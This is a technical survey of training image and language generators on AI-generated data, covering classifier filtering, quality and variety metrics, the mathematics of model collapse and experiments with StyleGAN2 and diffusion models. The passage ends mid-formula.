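# Training generative models on data made by other AI systems: feasibility, loss of variety, and filtering with classifiers

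## How a generator and a classifier can make a training set for another generator

A generative model, or generator, learns from a set of examples and can then produce new samples that resemble them. Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written prompts, is a generator, and so is the language model behind a chatbot. Its samples are synthetic data, as opposed to real data, which people collect from the world or make themselves. A classifier works in the other direction: it takes a sample and returns a label or a score. Together the two can build a training set for another generator, with little human labour:

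1. A first generator, which has learned from real data, produces a large pool of candidates.
2. A classifier gives each candidate a label, a score or both.
3. A rule turns the scores into decisions, for instance by keeping everything above a threshold. The accepted candidates become the training set, alone or mixed with real data.
4. A second generator trains on that set.

The second generator can be a new copy of the first or a different model. If it then supplies candidates for a third, the sequence is a training loop, and each round is a generation.

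A generator can easily produce many candidate training pictures. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) started from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. One model captioned every photograph, a language model rewrote each caption three ways, and each image generator drew a picture for the original caption and each rewrite. That gave 200,000 candidates per generator, or 2,000 for each class that had 500 real photographs. The model finally trained on these pictures was an image classifier, as in much of the literature. Flaws in the pictures matter more when training a generator, because it has to reproduce whatever is in them, while a classifier needs only the features that separate, for example, a cat from a dog.

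The usual motive is a shortage of real data. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, point to medicine and geophysics, where examples are scarce, and to growing models that need more data than is readily available. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models With Synthetic Data* starts from the same shortage. Labels add a separate expense because someone has to look at each picture. Privacy is the other common reason. A hospital could share pictures from a generator instead of its patients' scans. This protects patients only if the generator does not reproduce the scans it learned from, so some projects check for copies. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) describes a check that computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each synthetic scan and rejects the scan if its fingerprint differs by six or fewer bits from that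 of a real scan or a synthetic one already in the pool.

### What generators and classifiers compute

A generator in effect learns a probability distribution, which describes which images are common, which are rare and which never occur. The image experiments use three main designs. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the generator to raise this estimate for the images it makes. Every GAN therefore contains a classifier, but that classifier corrects the generator directly and does not choose training data for any model.

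A variational autoencoder has no such opponent. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, or more exactly into a small Gaussian distribution over codes, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that stray from a standard Gaussian, so that afterwards anyone can draw a random code and decode it into a new image. The results tend to be blurry. A diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image x₀ and corrupts it over many small steps,

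xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and βₜ sets how much of it enters at step t. After enough steps nothing of the image is left. The network learns to reverse the steps, and generation starts from pure noise and runs backwards.

A classifier's output is much smaller than an image. With ten categories, it is ten numbers between zero and one that add up to one. A discriminator returns a single number, the estimated probability that its input is real. Other scorers return a similarity with no natural scale, which is useful only for ranking. A classifier usually judges one sample at a time, so it can't detect a lack of variety across samples. If a generator produces ten thousand nearly identical, perfectly drawn sevens, each one should pass.

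### Labelling, selecting and detecting

People who propose adding a classifier can mean quite different things by it.

A classifier can add labels to a training set. GANs produce better images when trained with class labels, because the discriminator can then compare each generated image with real images of the same class. In *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) used ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, but kept only a fraction of the labels. They trained a network both to detect which of four angles an image had been rotated by, which needs no labels, and to classify the images that still had labels. The network then labelled the remaining images, and a GAN was trained on the result. With 10% of the true labels, the best version matched BigGAN, then the strongest model of its kind, which used all of them.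 With 20%, it outperformed BigGAN. All the images were real and only the labels were machine-made, so the experiment shows that a generator can learn from a classifier's labels but doesn't test learning from generated images.

A classifier can also select the generated samples that look most realistic or best fit a request. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) generated pictures of people in four groups, defined by sex and by blond or other hair. The generators did not always follow the prompt, so it filtered the images using CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors. One of the filter's two scores ranks each generated image by how close its vector is to the average vector of the real images in its group. This removes images that don't fit the group, but it presumably also removes correct but unusual ones, because they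 are far from the average too. One remedy is to judge the selection as a whole. A selection rule in *Let Training Guide Selection* does this by picking synthetic images one at a time so that the spread of their features, as measured by a covariance matrix, comes as close as possible to the spread in the real images.

Finally, the classifier can be an AI-image detector, which identifies generated samples for removal from the training set. Detectors have trouble with generators they were not trained on. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025) reviews work that trained detectors on some generators and tested them on later ones. The detectors generalized to some extent, but did much worse when the new generator had a very different architecture.

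A filter that keeps only the most realistic synthetic pictures is likely to keep the ones that are hardest to detect as synthetic later.

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects synthetic samples before training. It can be a classifier, a larger model, a person, or a program that runs generated code to see whether it works.

### Measuring quality and variety

Looking at a few pictures can reveal whether they are any good, but hardly whether anything is missing. The usual overall measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An existing image-recognition network, Inception, turns every real and every generated image into a vector of features. Each of the two clouds of vectors has a mean μ and a covariance Σ, and with x for real and g for generated,

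FID = ‖μₓ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σ_g − 2(ΣₓΣ_g)^½).

A lower FID is better. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have a standard deviation of 2 on that feature and generated ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1, even if every generated image is flawless. FID rises when variety shrinks, but it also rises when the images are bad, so one cannot tell from FID alone which has happened.

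Precision and recall measure image quality and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that look like real ones, meaning that they lie close to them in feature space. Recall is the share of the real data's variety that the generated images cover. A generator that should draw the digits 0 to 9 but draws only 0, 1 and 7, all perfectly, has a precision close to 1 and a recall of about 0.3. Another that draws all ten digits but makes half of its pictures illegible has a precision of about 0.5 and a high recall.

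Most image generators have a control that trades recall for precision. Alemohammad and colleagues put these controls on one scale, λ, which runs from 1 (sample the learned distribution unchanged) to 0 (draw only its most typical outputs). For a Gaussian model with mean μ and covariance Σ, applying λ means sampling with covariance λΣ. They call any preference for typical, good-looking output sampling bias, including picking the best pictures by hand. By that reasoning, a classifier that keeps only the top-scoring images also introduces sampling bias.

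Low recall is easy to overlook. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, twelve GANs each learned one combination of tumour class and viewing plane, and FID and precision could look encouraging during training while recall stayed low. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found something similar in text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Classifiers trained only on pictures from the newer models did worse on real photographs than those trained only on pictures from the older ones, even though the newer models drew more convincing pictures and followed prompts better. The newer models' pictures matched the labels less well and had narrowed to a conventionally attractive style, so filtering them for attractiveness would not have helped.

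### Mode collapse, model collapse and the next training set

Mode collapse is often confused with model collapse. Mode collapse happens inside one generator, which produces only a few of the kinds of output in its training data, such as a digit generator that produces only three of the digits. It can happen without any synthetic data. In *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, Gwern recalls that over years of training GANs on drawings made by people, a typical run broke down after a day or two, shrank to a limited range of faces, sometimes just one, or settled at a low, fuzzy quality.

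Model collapse happens over a training loop in which each model learns from the output of earlier ones and small losses add up. Rare cases, the tail of the distribution, are likely to be lost first. If one picture in ten thousand shows a heron and a model trains on five thousand pictures, its training set will often contain no herons, and a later model trained only on its output cannot learn about them. Some authors call it collapse when the distance from the real data keeps growing, while others require an error that grows without limit.

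Much depends on what goes into the next training set. Suppose a loop begins with 10,000 real pictures.

- **Replace.** Each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data. After four rounds the set holds 10,000 pictures, all from the latest model.
- **Accumulate.** All earlier data stay and each round adds to them. With 10,000 new pictures a round, the set has grown to 50,000 after four rounds, and a fifth of it is still real.
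- **Fresh data.** Each round brings in new real data next to the synthetic data, say 5,000 of each.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing old data and accumulating it, and also describes an intermediate rule that discards all old data but makes the new synthetic set larger each round. This rule helps separate two effects of accumulating, which both increases the amount of data and keeps the original real pictures. Alemohammad and colleagues instead study three loops. Their fully synthetic loop replaces old data, their fresh data loop is the one described above, and a third loop, between these two, keeps a fixed set of real data throughout. In their experiments with StyleGAN2, a GAN for faces, the third loop also kept old synthetic pictures, so it accumulated data. In their other experiments with a fixed real set, the synthetic pool did not grow this way.

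### Early versions of the idea

The parts of the proposal appeared in separate papers. *This dataset does not exist* (2019) tested whether a classifier could learn from generated images alone, and found ways to do much better than training on random output. Researchers began using classifiers to label data for GANs around the same time. A year after Lucic and colleagues' paper, *S2cGAN* (2020) already treated the simplest version as a naïve baseline. In that version, a labelling network is trained on the few labelled images and then labels the others, and BigGAN is trained on all of them.

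After Stable Diffusion's public release, hobbyists also thought of sorting its output. In a thread on the fast.ai forum, *Classifier free guidance... with classifiers?*, a user complained of six-fingered hands and a five-legged horse. The user wrote that since people already sort good pictures from bad, they could keep the bad ones and train a classifier to do the sorting. A reply suggested going further and using the classifier's gradients to improve a picture during generation. Nobody in the thread proposed training a new generator on the pictures that passed. LAION, which assembles open image datasets, came closer to that when it planned a project with Stable Horde, a volunteer network for generating images. Users would rate generated pictures and pick the best of each batch, and the ratings would be used to build a new dataset.

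*Releasing Vodka V2 and All the Details How We Made it* describes how the hobby group FollowFox fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial generator. For the second version, FollowFox used a dataset that was two and a half times as large and better cleaned, but judged the new model only marginally better than the first. *Class-Conditional self-reward mechanism for improved Text-to-Image models* (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures it had generated itself, using object-detection and captioning models as judges. The paper reports an improvement of at least 60% over existing commercial and research models, which is a very large gain for fine-tuning one open model and should be treated with caution until there is independent evidence.

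*Bootstrapping Diffusion Models*, a student project, usefully distinguishes bootstrapping, where a generator's pictures go back into its own training set, from ability transfer, where they go to a different model. Its main experiment shows how weak early evidence could be. The students trained a diffusion model on 22,000 photographs of faces, added 6,600 of its pictures to the photographs and trained again. They then used a GAN's discriminator to estimate how real 100 pictures from each model looked. The average score rose from 0.111 to 0.121, compared with 0.99 for real photographs. The students took this rise as a success, but the scores within each batch had a standard deviation of about 0.17, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance.

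### Where new information could come from

There is a general reason for doubting that any of this can work, and the blogger dblalock states it as a puzzle about language models. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Write W for the world, D for the first generator's real training data and S for its samples. If S depends on W only through D, then

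I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A second generator that learns from S alone cannot know more about the world than D contained. Yet paper after paper reports that models improve on generated data.

Some of those gains are easy to explain. When a strong model writes examples for a weak one, the weak model benefits from the strong one's better training data, and the inequality still holds. Small gains don't require new information, because a model rarely learns everything in its data, and extra samples can stabilize its training. dblalock attributes the remaining gains to the filter, which can discard samples that don't resemble the desired data. With a filter, the accepted samples depend on both D and the classifier's training data, but if the classifier learned only from D, the limit is unchanged. A reader's comment under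 the post makes the related point that these gains don't come from nothing, since they depend on the training data of every model in the filter and on the human work of defining the task.

To explain any reported success, we therefore need to identify the source of the information that the first generator lacked. Possible sources are the classifier's own training data, human ratings, a stronger model, real data added along the way, or something in the original data that the first generator had failed to learn.

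## Mathematical results on training with unfiltered output

Nobody can calculate in advance what will happen when image generators are trained in a loop, each on the previous one's output, but mathematicians can solve much simpler loops exactly. The loops they solve usually have no filter, so the solutions show what goes wrong without a classifier, and how fast.

### A Gaussian refitted to its own samples

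Take a generator that produces single numbers from a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The number could be one feature of an image, such as its brightness. The loop follows the replace rule:

1. Draw n samples from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute their average and their variance.
3. Use these two numbers as the mean and variance of the next Gaussian, and start again.

The model has exactly the right form and the fitting procedure is sound. The only error comes from sampling, because n samples never have quite the same mean and variance as the distribution behind them. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write the loop as a recursion. If Mₖ is the mean and Sₖ² the variance after k rounds, then

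Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ + (Sₖ/√n) · z,

Sₖ₊₁² = Sₖ² · χ²/(n − 1),

where z is a fresh standard Gaussian number and χ² is the sum of the squares of n − 1 such numbers.

The mean takes a random walk. No step favours either direction, but later steps do not correct earlier errors, so the mean's expected squared distance from μ grows by σ²/n each round. With n = 100, its root-mean-square distance from μ reaches σ, one original standard deviation, after 100 rounds.

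Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, so its expected value stays at σ². But the variance itself shrinks to zero with probability one, or "almost surely", because gains and losses of equal size do not cancel when multiplied (1.1 times 0.9 is 0.99). The logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), which is negative, so by the law of large numbers the sum of these logarithms tends to minus infinity and the variance tends to zero. For n = 100, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 0.0101 a round on average. After 100 rounds, the typical variance, meaning the geometric mean over runs, is about e^(−1.01), or 0.36, of the original.

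The expected value can stay constant only because a few runs end up with an enormous variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, make this precise for a slightly simpler loop in which the mean is known. After T rounds the expected squared error of the variance is

[(1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1] · σ⁴,

which grows without limit, while the probability that the variance lies below any given threshold, however small, goes to 1. For n = 100 and T = 100 the formula gives about 6.2σ⁴. That corresponds to an error of 2.5 times the original variance, even though a typical run has simply lost almost two thirds of it. Much of the literature defines collapse by the expected error, which can be a poor guide to what will happen to a developer who trains one sequence of models. A probability is more useful here.

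The same caution applies to the best-known theorem in the field. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) study Gaussian models with any number of dimensions, and the original data need not be Gaussian. They prove that the covariance goes to zero almost surely and that the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution (roughly, how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other) grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that this distance grows because the mean wanders, not because variety vanishes. Suresh and colleagues note that in any single run even the mean eventually settles, because its steps shrink along with the variance, so a typical run ends with a very narrow distribution centered somewhat away from the original mean.

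All this is very slow when n is large. The typical variance takes about n rounds to fall to 37% of its starting value, so with 50,000 samples a round it would take about 50,000 generations. Suresh and colleagues also give a guarantee for individual runs,

Pr(Sₖ > ε) ≤ (σ/ε) · e^(−k/(4n − 1)),

in which the number of rounds again scales with n. Nobody is going to train 50,000 generations of image generators.

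Sampling bias makes the variance shrink much faster. With the control λ from the previous section, each model draws its samples with variance λS² instead of S². At λ = 0.7, five generations leave about 0.7⁵ of the variance, or 17%. Sampling error alone would take about 176 generations to reduce the variance that far with n = 100, and about 89,000 with n = 50,000. Larger batches don't help, because even an infinite batch drawn at λ = 0.7 has only 70% of the variance. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero for every λ ≤ 1, and observe that a smaller λ also keeps the mean from wandering. With λ = 0.7 and n = 100, the mean ends up only about 0.15 standard deviations from where it began. The outputs therefore stay plausible while becoming more alike, a pattern that also appears in experiments with image generators.

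### Categories that disappear

Variety can also mean the number of different things a generator produces. To put numbers on the heron example from the previous section, suppose that each new model simply adopts the frequencies in its training set. If herons have a probability of 0.001 and the training set has 1,000 pictures, the chance that it contains no heron is

(1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the training sample contains no herons, the next model gives them a probability of zero, and so does every later one. If it contains some, their frequency drifts up or down at random until they disappear or become the only category. The loop stops changing only when a single category is left. Because the expected frequency never changes, the chance that a given category is the one left equals its original share, which for herons is one in a thousand.

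How long a rare category lasts depends mainly on how many examples of it the data contained at the start. Suresh and colleagues find that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to this count. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give a convenient approximation. If a category has probability p and each round draws N samples, the chance that it has vanished by round τ is about

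e^(−2Np/τ).

A category with one expected example (Np = 1) has an 82% chance of disappearing by round 10. One with 100 expected examples is almost certain to remain at round 10 and has a 14% chance of disappearing by round 100. These probabilities depend only on the product Np, so a single heron in a dataset of a million pictures is as likely to disappear as a single heron in a dataset of a thousand.

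Benati and colleagues use this to predict when a loop will lose its first category. With 100 categories of unequal size and a million samples per round, their formula gives 46.4 rounds, and 1,000 simulated loops took 45.6 on average. A category with an average share of the samples, 10,000, would have been safe for that long, so the early losses must come from very rare categories. They then tested the formula on a small neural network that learned sequences with 30 possible states and retrained repeatedly on its own predictions. Over 100 such loops, with 100,000 samples per round, the first state disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times matched the formula closely. They also suggest that the timing does not depend on the model's architecture, but there is little evidence for this so far because they tried only one small architecture.

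Total collapse, when just one category remains, takes much longer. Schaeffer and colleagues give the expected number of rounds as proportional to

D · H,

where D is the number of samples per round and H is the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads over its categories. For two equally common categories this is right, and the wait is about 1.4D rounds. With many categories the formula overstates the time. Each sample in this loop is in effect a copy of a random sample from the round before, so one can trace its line of descent backwards. Any two samples have the same parent with probability 1/D, and adding up the waiting times until all D lines have merged gives about 2D rounds. After that every sample belongs to the category of one common ancestor, no matter how many categories there were at the start. The expected time therefore grows with entropy only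 up to a ceiling of about 2D.

The ceiling makes little difference to the practical conclusion about total collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues put the stock of public text at around a quadrillion tokens (word fragments), and infer that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That inference is reasonable for total collapse but far too reassuring for the tail, the rare items in the data. About 37% of the items that occur exactly once in a data set vanish in the first round, whether the set has a thousand items or a quadrillion, and large collections of text and pictures contain a great many such items. Schaeffer and colleagues expect real tail data to be lost, but say they cannot tell how much or how quickly.

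### Keeping the old data

The loops described so far discard the old data each round. A simple example, estimating the mean of a Gaussian with known variance σ², shows what changes when the data accumulate instead.

Under replacement, each model's mean is the previous model's mean plus a sampling error with variance σ²/n. These errors are independent, so their variances add. After ten rounds, counting the fit to real data as the first, the expected squared error is 10σ²/n.

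Under accumulation, let Aₖ be the average of all k batches collected so far, and eₖ the sampling error of batch k. The model that produces batch k has mean Aₖ₋₁, so the batch has an average of Aₖ₋₁ + eₖ. The k − 1 earlier batches also average Aₖ₋₁. Hence

Aₖ = [(k − 1)·Aₖ₋₁ + Aₖ₋₁ + eₖ] / k = Aₖ₋₁ + eₖ/k.

The old batches dilute the new error by a factor of k, so round k adds only σ²/(n·k²) to the expected squared error. The total is

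(σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …),

and this series converges to π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 1.55 times the first model's, compared with 10 times under replacement.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* established this bound for linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend it to exponential families, a large class of standard statistical models that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson distribution for counts and logistic regression. In all of them, replacement multiplies the error by G after G rounds, while accumulation multiplies it by the sum of 1/g² from g = 1 to G, which never exceeds π²/6. The same ratios hold for the expected loss on real test data. The result assumes that the real data come from a distribution in the model family, and it holds in the limit of large n with the number of rounds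 fixed.

The intermediate rule from the previous section discards the old data but draws a larger batch each time. Xu and colleagues show that the error in the mean is then σ² times the sum of the reciprocals of the batch sizes. The values in the table come from their formula and the π²/6 series, with the first model's error set to 1.

| Rule | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
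| Replace, n samples every round | 10 | 100 | none |
| Replace, batches of n, 2n, 3n, … | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| Replace, batches of n, 2n, 4n, … | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Accumulate, n new samples a round | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The setups in the second and fourth rows use equally large training sets in every round, so the difference between their results comes entirely from keeping the old data. Without the old data, the batches have to grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the estimator is biased. Doubling the batch size each round is enough, but the tenth batch is then 512 times the size of the first. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for regression and Gaussian fitting, and shows that it holds in almost every run, not only on average.

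Training on all the accumulated data also takes more compute with each generation. Dey and Donoho therefore simulated a rule that needs less compute, under which each model trains on n samples picked at random from that data. Over 100 generations, the error stayed far below that of replacement but above π²/6, and the simulation did not show whether it had levelled off or was still rising slowly.

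No entry in the table is below 1 because, by the data processing inequality, the synthetic data cannot improve the average estimate. Accumulation limits the damage, but the estimate is always worse than the one from the original n real samples alone. At the limit, it is as accurate as an estimate from about 61% as many real samples.

A single run can still improve by chance. Xu and colleagues calculate the probability that a model trained on synthetic data beats its predecessor trained on real data. For the Gaussian mean, this probability after one round is arctan(2)/π, or about 35%, if the real and synthetic batches are the same size. It approaches one half when the synthetic batch is much larger. A single before-and-after comparison that favours the retrained model is therefore weak evidence that synthetic data helped, and anyone who reports such a gain should repeat the whole loop several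 times.

### When more data stop helping

Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues published two less encouraging results in 2024. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe them, *A Tale of Tails* treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its training set grows. *Strong Model Collapse* concludes that synthetic data generally cause a critical degradation even when mixed with real data, unless the synthetic share of the training set shrinks towards zero.

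Both effects already appear in the simple models above. Suppose a generator has lost rare categories that together make up 2% of the real distribution. A model trained only on its output will miss that 2%, however many samples it gets. The model's loss at first falls with more data, as it would with real data, and then flattens out.

For the effect of mixing, suppose that 1% of the training set comes from a generator whose mean is wrong by one standard deviation, and that the model averages all N samples without distinguishing them. The mean is then off by 0.01σ however large N becomes. The squared error is roughly

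σ²/N + 0.0001σ².

The two terms are equal at N = 10,000. With a million generated samples, the error is about 100 times what a million real samples would give.

This calculation assumes that the generator's error stays the same as the training set grows and that training gives synthetic and real samples equal weight. The first assumption fails if a developer uses better generators for larger data sets, and the second can be avoided if the developer can recognise synthetic samples and weight them differently. Whether the collapse counts as "strong" also depends on the standard of comparison. After 100 rounds of accumulation, the squared error in the table is only 1.63 times that of the first model, but 163 times what it would have been if all 100 batches had been real. The π²/6 bound and strong collapse are therefore compatible, and which of them matters depends on whether the developer could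 have obtained the extra real data.

### One real example per round

A much more optimistic claim circulated in May 2026, when a King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), announced that a single data point from the outside world prevents collapse in all cases. The study appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, but the claims in its preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), are more qualified.

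The preprint, like the work of Dey and Donoho, deals with exponential families. These are distributions of the form

f(s | θ) = exp(Σₐ θₐφₐ(s)) / Z(θ),

where the φₐ are a fixed list of features of the sample s, the θₐ are adjustable parameters and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training matches the average of each feature in the model to its average in the data. If a loop of such models trains by maximum likelihood on its own output alone, it collapses. One of the examples is a simple model of magnetism, a row of independent switches that each point up or down. The loop ends with all switches up or all down, in every sample.

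The "one data point" is one real example added in every round, alongside M synthetic ones. Jangjoo and colleagues find that the parameters then settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation. With m real examples a round and no other intervention, the long-run probability of finding the parameters at θ is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q | θ)),

where q is the real distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model fits q. Surprisingly, M does not appear, so the result holds even if the synthetic examples outnumber the real one by a billion to one. A larger M weakens the pull of the real example in each round, but it also reduces the sampling error by which the parameters wander. Over about M rounds, both effects add up to something that no longer depends on M.

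However, the formula also shows that the surviving model can be very poor. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, it gives long-run fluctuations with a variance of σ²/(2m), which is the accuracy of an estimate from 2m real samples. If the loop began with 50,000 real samples and then received one real sample a round, its estimate of the mean would eventually be about as accurate as one made from two real samples. The loop would avoid collapse in the sense of vanishing variety, but it would still lose nearly everything in the original data. A hundred real samples a round would give about the accuracy of 200, and keeping the original 50,000 would be far better than either.

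Jangjoo and colleagues show that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can also prevent collapse without any real data. The model stays varied, but its long-run distribution depends only on the penalty, so its variety no longer reflects the world. Regularisation does not always work. In a Poisson model for counts, one natural penalty still let the loop collapse to a generator that produces only zeros, and adding real data prevented this.

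According to the preprint, whether and how much real data help depends on the model and on where the data come from, a weaker claim than "in all cases". King's College London says the published study also found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. This is some evidence that the effect extends beyond exponential families, but it remains untested in large generators.

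### From simple models to deep networks

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in a training loop. A finite sample misses part of the true distribution. A model may be unable to represent that distribution, as when a single Gaussian has to fit data with two separate peaks. And the training procedure may fail to find the best model even with unlimited data. Nearly all the calculations above isolate the sampling error. They show that sampling error alone is enough to destroy variety, that rare cases disappear first, and that keeping old data changes how the error grows.

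These results are much less reliable for predicting how fast models deteriorate. A Gaussian refitted to 50,000 samples a round loses about 0.01% of its variance in five generations, yet image generators can deteriorate visibly in that time. Sampling error of this kind is too small to explain the difference. More likely causes are sampling bias and the other two sources of error, which push every generation in the same direction. If each model adds a faint grid pattern to its pictures, the next one learns the pattern as part of the data, and training on larger batches only makes it learn the pattern more precisely.

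In exponential families, Jangjoo and colleagues find that expected entropy falls at a rate proportional to the number of parameters, so bigger models trained in a loop should lose variety faster. A Gaussian for colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. After a single fit to 500 photographs, it can vary in at most 499 dimensions, so at least 2,573 have no variance. Deep generators often have more parameters than training examples and still produce varied pictures, so the classical formulas do not apply to them directly, as Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge.

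The simple models are too pessimistic in one respect. The category model gives zero probability to anything absent from its training data, whereas a neural network generalises. A generator trained on pictures of herons and pictures of snow may be able to draw a heron in the snow even if its training set contains no such picture. A missing combination can therefore come back, though a missing kind of bird probably can't.

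Theorists have started to include such properties of real networks. *A Theoretical Perspective* finds that whether a loop succeeds depends on both the architecture and the proportion of real to synthetic data, and a stability theorem by Bertrand and colleagues assumes that the first generator is already good. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an error that grows exponentially over the loop unless there is enough real data, whereas Dey and Donoho derive linear growth. Both rates occur even in the Gaussian loop, since under replacement the expected squared error of the mean grows linearly and that of the variance grows exponentially. A growth rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the quantity and the model are specified.

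## Experiments with image generators and no filter

The formulas for Gaussians and categories cannot predict how fast a deep image generator deteriorates when it trains on its own output, so researchers have to measure it. In the founding experiments, Alemohammad and colleagues ran all three of their loops (synthetic data only, synthetic data plus a fixed real set, and synthetic data plus fresh real data). They trained every model from scratch and used no filter.

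### Faces and digits trained on their own kind

For faces they used StyleGAN2 and FFHQ, a standard collection of 70,000 portrait photographs, which they shrank to 128 by 128 pixels. In the synthetic-only loop, each later model trained on 70,000 pictures from its predecessor. For digits they used a diffusion model and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This model took a label as input that specified which digit to generate. Inception is poorly suited to evaluating digits, so they computed FID with a small digit-recognition network instead. The digit FIDs therefore can't be compared with the face FIDs.

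Over six generations of the synthetic-only loop without sampling bias, the faces got worse, with FID rising from about 5 to about 20 in the plots. Precision fell from about 0.7 to 0.6 and recall from about 0.4 to 0.1, so the models lost variety much faster than quality.

The faces also developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with every generation. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that it comes from the StyleGAN2 architecture. Larger batches cannot average out a systematic error, but this one is visible, so a classifier could in principle catch it.

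The digits became illegible. In a two-dimensional map of the images, the ten clusters of synthetic digits moved away from the real ones and merged into one by the tenth generation, even though the model still received a label for every digit. FID had risen well above 100. A GAN trained on the same digits for 100 generations worsened throughout in FID, precision and recall.

Keeping the real data slowed the decline. In the fixed-real loop for faces, every model trained on the 70,000 photographs plus the images generated by all earlier models, so by the sixth generation the set held 350,000 synthetic faces and was one sixth real. FID, precision and recall all worsened, but more slowly, and the cross-hatching was fainter. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that fixed real data only delay an inevitable decline, but six generations are too few to show that it is inevitable. When data accumulate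 in the simple models, the error also rises at first and then approaches a ceiling, and the early part of that curve looks much like the start of unlimited growth.

### Sampling bias keeps pictures sharp and makes them alike

The runs with sampling bias give the most important result for filtering. In StyleGAN2, truncation controls this bias by pulling the random input towards its average, which produces more typical faces. In a diffusion model, classifier-free guidance controls it. The network predicts the noise with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions with a strength w. Alemohammad and colleagues convert w to their scale by λ = 1/(1 + w), so w = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

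In the synthetic-only loop, faces at λ = 0.7 and digits at λ = 0.5 kept or improved their precision over the generations, but recall fell faster than without the bias, and FID still rose. The digits stayed perfectly legible but converged towards one version of each digit, with a recall of zero. By the fifth generation, the faces looked plausible but had grown visibly alike. Checking only whether the pictures looked good would have missed this loss of variety.

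Including real data in training did not remove the effect. With all 60,000 real digits in every round, FID after ten generations was roughly 1.4 at λ = 0.8, 4 at λ = 0.66 and 10 at λ = 0.5. When the training set also kept the digits from all earlier models, FID at λ = 0.5 was about 6.

These settings are mild for text-to-image software, which usually expresses guidance as 1 + w. A common value of 7 corresponds to λ of about 0.14. Building a training set from such a model at its usual settings already introduces a strong sampling bias, and a classifier that then keeps the most typical pictures adds to it. But a filter need not behave like guidance, because guidance favours pictures typical of the generator's own output, while a classifier trained on real pictures can add information that the generator lacks.

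### How much synthetic data a fresh-data loop tolerates

The decline can stop if every round includes new real data. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a first model on either 2,000 or 3,000 real digits, then trained the model in each later round on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 synthetic ones. FID settled at the same level within a few rounds whichever first model they used. The first model's influence therefore disappears, which helps if that model was poor but is a loss if it had learned from a large collection that is no longer available. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses in more detail where such a loop settles when diffusion models train on a constant share of fresh real data.

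To find out whether the synthetic data help, Alemohammad and colleagues compared the loop with a model trained once, on real data only. The effective sample size is the number of real samples this model would need to match the loop's long-run accuracy. The synthetic data help if it exceeds n_r, the number of real samples the loop receives per round. They computed the effective sample size for 100-dimensional Gaussians, not for images.

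Without sampling bias, synthetic data appeared always to help in these simulations. They contain no new information, but they carry over some of what earlier models learned from earlier real samples. For the mean of a Gaussian, the effective size works out at

n_r · (1 + q),

where q is the synthetic share of the training set. Equal amounts of real and synthetic data are then worth 1.5 times the real data alone, and the gain can never exceed a factor of two. Drawing the synthetic samples from many earlier models, and not only the latest, raised the effective size further in the simulations, with diminishing returns.

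Sampling bias changes this, because every synthetic sample now also pulls the variance down. If a share p of each training set is real, the variance settles at a fraction

p / (1 − (1 − p)λ)

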